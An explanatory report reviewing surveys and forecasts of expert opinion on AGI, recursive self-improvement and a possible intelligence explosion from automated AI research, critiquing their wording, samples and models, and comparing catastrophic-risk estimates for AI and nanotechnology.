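Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. A PhD student said this might be hard to learn because most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, experts with decades of experience struggle to pick out the important ones, and machine learning tends to reproduce what is typical. Kirgis and colleagues later saw a similar weakness in their agents.

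According to Field, the most common reason for doubting that recursive self-improvement is near was that general intelligence may need a breakthrough. These sceptics seem to think that general intelligence must come first. However, they named missing abilities such as memory, creativity, taste and recognising true hypotheses. A system could have all of these in AI research alone, so their objection supports the narrow reading of general intelligence much better than the broad one.

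The news outlet Cybernews ran a small survey on AGI and recursive self-improvement from 1 to 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports answers from 103 researchers who had written or contributed to papers on AI. Under the survey's definitions, AGI had to be able to do some tasks outside its training, and recursive self-improvement could include a little human involvement.

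About 26% of the surveyed researchers (27 people) thought that recursive self-improvement already existed, and 22% (23 people) thought that AGI did, so at least four believed that recursive self-improvement had arrived without AGI. Including those who expected each within two years raises the totals to 49 and 48. The group therefore expected the two at about the same time, but this does not show whether they thought one required the other. Just over half thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. About 70% thought superintelligence would, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*.

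### What 22 researchers jointly say

In September 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) urged governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. Its 22 co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper is a joint statement, so it reflects what they could agree to publish and does not measure how many other experts share their view. Some of the co-authors, including Tom Davidson, Daniel Eth and Anton Korinek, also wrote growth models and estimates that bear on the question, so their support is not independent of that work.

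The best AI systems can now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours or days, up from tasks that take seconds in 2023. The surveyed experts think the resulting productivity gains have not reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, although newer systems are "likely approaching" it. They expect AI to take over much more of the work in the next few years, and they think people should take the possibility of full automation within that time seriously.

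Their most specific date is mid-2028, by which time AI might be able to complete AI research projects that take people months. They call this a tentative extrapolation, and it assumes that METR's time horizons keep doubling about every three months. Seven doublings from September 2026 to June 2028 would turn an eight-hour limit into 128 working days. If each doubling took four months, the limit would be only 38 working days. Naam's figures for real research tasks at OpenAI suggest even slower growth.

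Chan and colleagues also estimate what could happen after full automation, using published estimates that put the returns to software research between 1.2 and 1.9. Software efficiency now doubles about every four and a half months. In their calculation, each doubling after full automation would take about 76% as long as the one before, so nine doublings would take about 17 months. Progress would then be more than ten times as fast as it is today.

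This calculation predicts rapid progress because it uses a model in which progress soon becomes infinite. If the doublings continued to shorten in the same way, infinitely many of them would take only about 19 months. The ninth would take about two weeks, whereas training a leading model can take three months or more. Developers can keep improving a model after its main training, but Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much improvement this allows.

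The calculation also implies that doubling the number of researchers makes research about 2.6 times as fast. Duplicated work would normally keep this figure below two. Rapid growth in computing power is a likely explanation for the higher figure, and Chan and colleagues warn that this growth could make the returns look too high. If the returns stayed the same but doubling the researchers made research only 1.5 times as fast, the tenfold speed-up would take about three years, which is still very fast but leaves twice as long to respond.

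This mechanism needs only expert-level skill at AI research and development. Chan and colleagues say that AI might surpass people at mathematics or hacking long before it surpassed them in general. They also accept that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up other technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen without a singularity in the loose sense.

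Many more people signed a shorter statement. Field reports that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open statement that their companies "could be close to automating AI research". People who disagreed had no opposing statement to sign, so this number does not measure the balance of opinion either.

### How much the wording changes the dates

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* contains the newest results in a survey series that began in 2016. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, published it in September 2026, but the responses date from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the team invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues, and about one in ten replied. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less.

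Respondents estimated when there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined estimate was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. When respondents in 2024 were asked instead about automating every occupation, the combined estimate was 2098. This 56-year gap is hard to explain, because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. AI Impacts considers the reason unclear, though differences in definition and wording probably contribute.

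*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises another doubt. It cites an analysis of a limited set of old predictions, in which forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they made the forecast. The 2023 and 2024 answers, 24 and 18 years ahead, fit this pattern, but the 2016 answer, 45 years ahead, does not.

*Introducing LEAP*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a panel of experts who considered a "rapid" scenario in which, among other things, AI compresses years of research into days or weeks. Critics pointed out that the institute had presented one result as a 23% chance of this happening by 2030. The corrected version explains that the average expert had predicted that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that this scenario had come closest to what happened. An expert could give that answer while being certain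 that most panelists would choose a slower scenario.

### Replicators and AI in the same survey

Participants at a July 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford filled in an informal survey about disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports separate estimates for nanotechnology and superintelligent AI. The table gives the median answers.

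| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| The biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

The median estimate of the chance of extinction was the same for nanotechnology weapons and AI, and ten times the median for a nanotechnology accident. This fits Freitas's view that deliberate misuse of replicators is a bigger danger than an accident. Respondents also seem to have expected fewer limited disasters from AI, since the AI medians for a billion deaths and for extinction are equal. But neither nanotechnology row is an estimate for gray goo, because a nanotechnology weapon need not copy itself and an accident could take many forms.

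The survey is a poor guide to expert opinion in general. Sandberg and Bostrom do not say how many people answered, and they recommend treating the results with caution. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the medians could be too high. People who attend a conference on catastrophes may also be unusually worried about them. A similar effect appears in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), where people attending an event at Harvard gave an average estimate of 50.5% before it began, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers who answered a very similar question in 2023.

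That question concerned the chance that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". It covers more outcomes than the 2008 question and sets no deadline, so the answers are not directly comparable. The researchers' median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, while the average rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. Because people tend to give round numbers, a small change in opinion can move a median from one round number to the next. When Portfolio combines three versions of the 2024 question, only 51% of respondents gave 10% or more.

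*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts surveyed in late 2025 placed weapons and cyberattacks among the five most severe AI harms to expect within five years. This category includes biological weapons, some of which replicate. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or just $100 billion in losses, which a single severe hurricane can cause, so these estimates are little guide to the risk of extinction.
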